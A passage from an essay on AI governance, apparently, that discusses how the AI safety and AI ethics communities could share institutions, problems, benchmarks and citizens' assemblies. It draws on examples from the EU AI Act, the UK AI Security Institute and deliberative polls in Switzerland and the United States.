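Governments can reduce the competition for attention by giving one body responsibility for both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. About 30 governments back the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as weapons and loss of control over AI.

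Roytburg and Miller nevertheless criticize the report for concentrating on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias and fairness. This understates how much the report covers those topics, though they may be right about its emphasis. They find the opposite fault in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but does not deal with long-term catastrophe. Neither document is binding, so widening the scope of either is fairly easy, because adding a chapter does not take money or staff from another.

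The AI Act binds companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as a law about present harms rather than speculative ones, and most of it does address present harms. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on AI used in areas such as hiring and policing. But a separate chapter requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act therefore covers both concerns, largely through separate rules. A company that uses AI in hiring can comply without thinking about the rules for model developers, and vice versa. The same is true of the experts who advise them.

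When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. In February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

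The government kept the dangers that police and intelligence agencies deal with, including near-term harms such as fraud and child abuse, and dropped discrimination, the harm most closely identified with AI ethics. It therefore did not simply put the future ahead of the present. A narrow remit can be sensible if another body with similar staff and access to models takes on discrimination. Otherwise it confirms many AI ethics researchers' suspicion that "safety" does not include the people they study.

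### Shared problems and shared venues

The two research communities already work on some of the same problems, and pointing this out may be the simplest way to bring them together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and argue only for bridging problems. Researchers can work on a common problem without liking each other or sharing a philosophy.

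The most promising problem for these institutions is whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to. In the small set of papers that engage with the other field or combine ideas from both, about three-quarters of those from each side raised questions of this kind. Essentially the same criticism might appear in an ethics paper about a benchmark that never defines what it measures and in a safety paper about a supposed lie detector for language models that responds to the word "not" instead of to falsehood.

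Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model treat marginalized groups worse. A safety team that measured only toxicity and an ethics team that measured only bias would both miss this trade-off. They also suggest joint work on how multiple AI systems behave together, which only six of the papers discussed. Systems built from the same components might all fail at once, whether they are screening job applicants or running power grids.

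Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would measure both concerns. To do well, a model would have to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. Such a benchmark needs a rule for combining the two scores. Suppose model A scores 90 for resistance and 50 for fairness, and model B scores 70 for both. The models tie at 70 if the scores are averaged, but B wins 70 to 50 if each model is ranked by its lower score. Choosing a rule means deciding how to weigh fairness against security, so researchers from the two sides would have to negotiate part of their disagreement before they could publish a ranking.

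They also want the communities to exchange methods. Tracing a model's internal computations could help auditors find the source of a bias, and participatory work could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow.

Finally, they propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. They note that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for which they wrote the paper, tends to have separate safety and ethics tracks in its call for papers. A co-authorship rule would certainly produce joint papers, but some researchers might work together only to satisfy the rule. A better measure of success would be whether co-authors wrote together again when no rule required it.

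### Mini-publics on AI

Citizens who work in neither field can consider both concerns without a professional reputation to defend. The method with the best evidence is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups to prepare questions for experts who disagree, and then repeat the survey. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses such polls to judge how language models influence people, deliberation can significantly reduce polarization on complex policy matters. The finding does not extend to symbolic issues that mainly express identity. AI policy should therefore be a good subject for deliberation as long as opinions about it have not become a way to express party loyalty.

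*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how far apart the two most extreme opinions in small groups were before and after discussion. The gap narrowed on average however participants had prepared, and it narrowed most among those who had first reflected on the issue with guidance from an AI. People may converge because they have learned something or because they want to be agreeable, and the researchers do not treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself.

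A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland shows how a mini-public on AI works in practice. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a survey about AI, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members at random from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

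The adjustment corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44.0% of survey respondents, 49.2% of volunteers and 37.5% of members. People on the political right (8 or above on a scale up to 10) made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the members who gave their position. No adjustment could correct for the nine in ten people who never answered the letter, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

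The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members learned about AI, compared their own experiences of it, and agreed on rules for listening and sharing speaking time. They then chose the issues that mattered most to them and drafted proposals, without using AI. They approved 20, including a federal AI office, support for workers who have to change careers, labels for works made by humans, and measures against cybercrime. Most of the themes concern near-term harms. But in a message introducing the proposals, members used the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" to call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself.

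The earlier survey suggests that the public does not see the two concerns as rivals. Of the respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses and 50% about biased decisions. When asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, they gave 36.4% of their choices to privacy and 21.3% to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

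The survey was taken before the assembly, and members approved the proposals as a group, so neither the survey nor the approval shows whether left- and right-leaning members moved closer together. The choice of host may also have mattered. Universities are a natural host because 57% of respondents trusted them to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies. But a center that does AI research has a stake in what citizens conclude about AI.

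*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a United States poll designed so that it can measure such movement. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, because opinions may shift during the same weeks even without deliberation. For example, if the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell from 20 points to 8 among participants and from 20 to 15 in the control group, deliberation would account for about 7 of the 12 points.

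The American participants discussed work, health care, housing and consumer rights. A poll on a law of this kind can show whether parties move closer on near-term harms, but not how people rank those harms against catastrophe. To find that out, organisers would have to brief participants on both and ask them to divide a budget or a legislative timetable between the two.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, should decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. An assembly of this kind would have to weigh catastrophe directly against present needs. It would also depend on governments and companies to carry out its decisions, even though it is supposed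 to be independent of them.

### The case against bridging

Some conflicts would remain however much contact the two sides had. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes over resources to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. Someone who considers this practically impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if they get on well with the people spending it. A joint institute would still have to divide its budget, and the losing side would have a grievance against its own colleagues.

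The two communities also want different people to hold power, as the manifestos of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute show. The same conflict arises over models that companies release for anyone to download and modify. AI safety researchers focus mainly on misuse of these models, while some AI ethics researchers worry more that keeping models closed would leave a few companies in charge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for joint technical work on this problem, but experiments can't determine how much central control a society should accept.

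Separation also has benefits. Two communities with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis could dilute both. Even open confrontation can be useful, because it shows whose evidence counts and who decides what to fund. Stix and Maas agree that variety is good for a field and do not want the communities to merge. But a field can have variety without splitting into two camps. Bristow and colleagues argue that when people sort themselves into opposing groups, fewer of them hold mixed views, and people with mixed views are often the ones who can explain each side to the other.

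A merged agenda is also easier for companies to co-opt. A company could endorse "responsible AI", fund the research least inconvenient to it, and answer critics by citing its support for the whole agenda. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar danger, in which people mention the other field's concerns as cover without changing what they do. Critics on a joint institute's payroll also have more to lose by objecting than critics outside it.

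These objections apply more strongly to a merger than to limited cooperation. A duty to report incidents does not require the two communities to share a budget, a theory or an employer, and researchers in each could keep criticizing the other. Legislators could also make the duty expire after five years unless they renew it. Each community would then have to review the reports and decide whether the law still covered the harms its members worry about.
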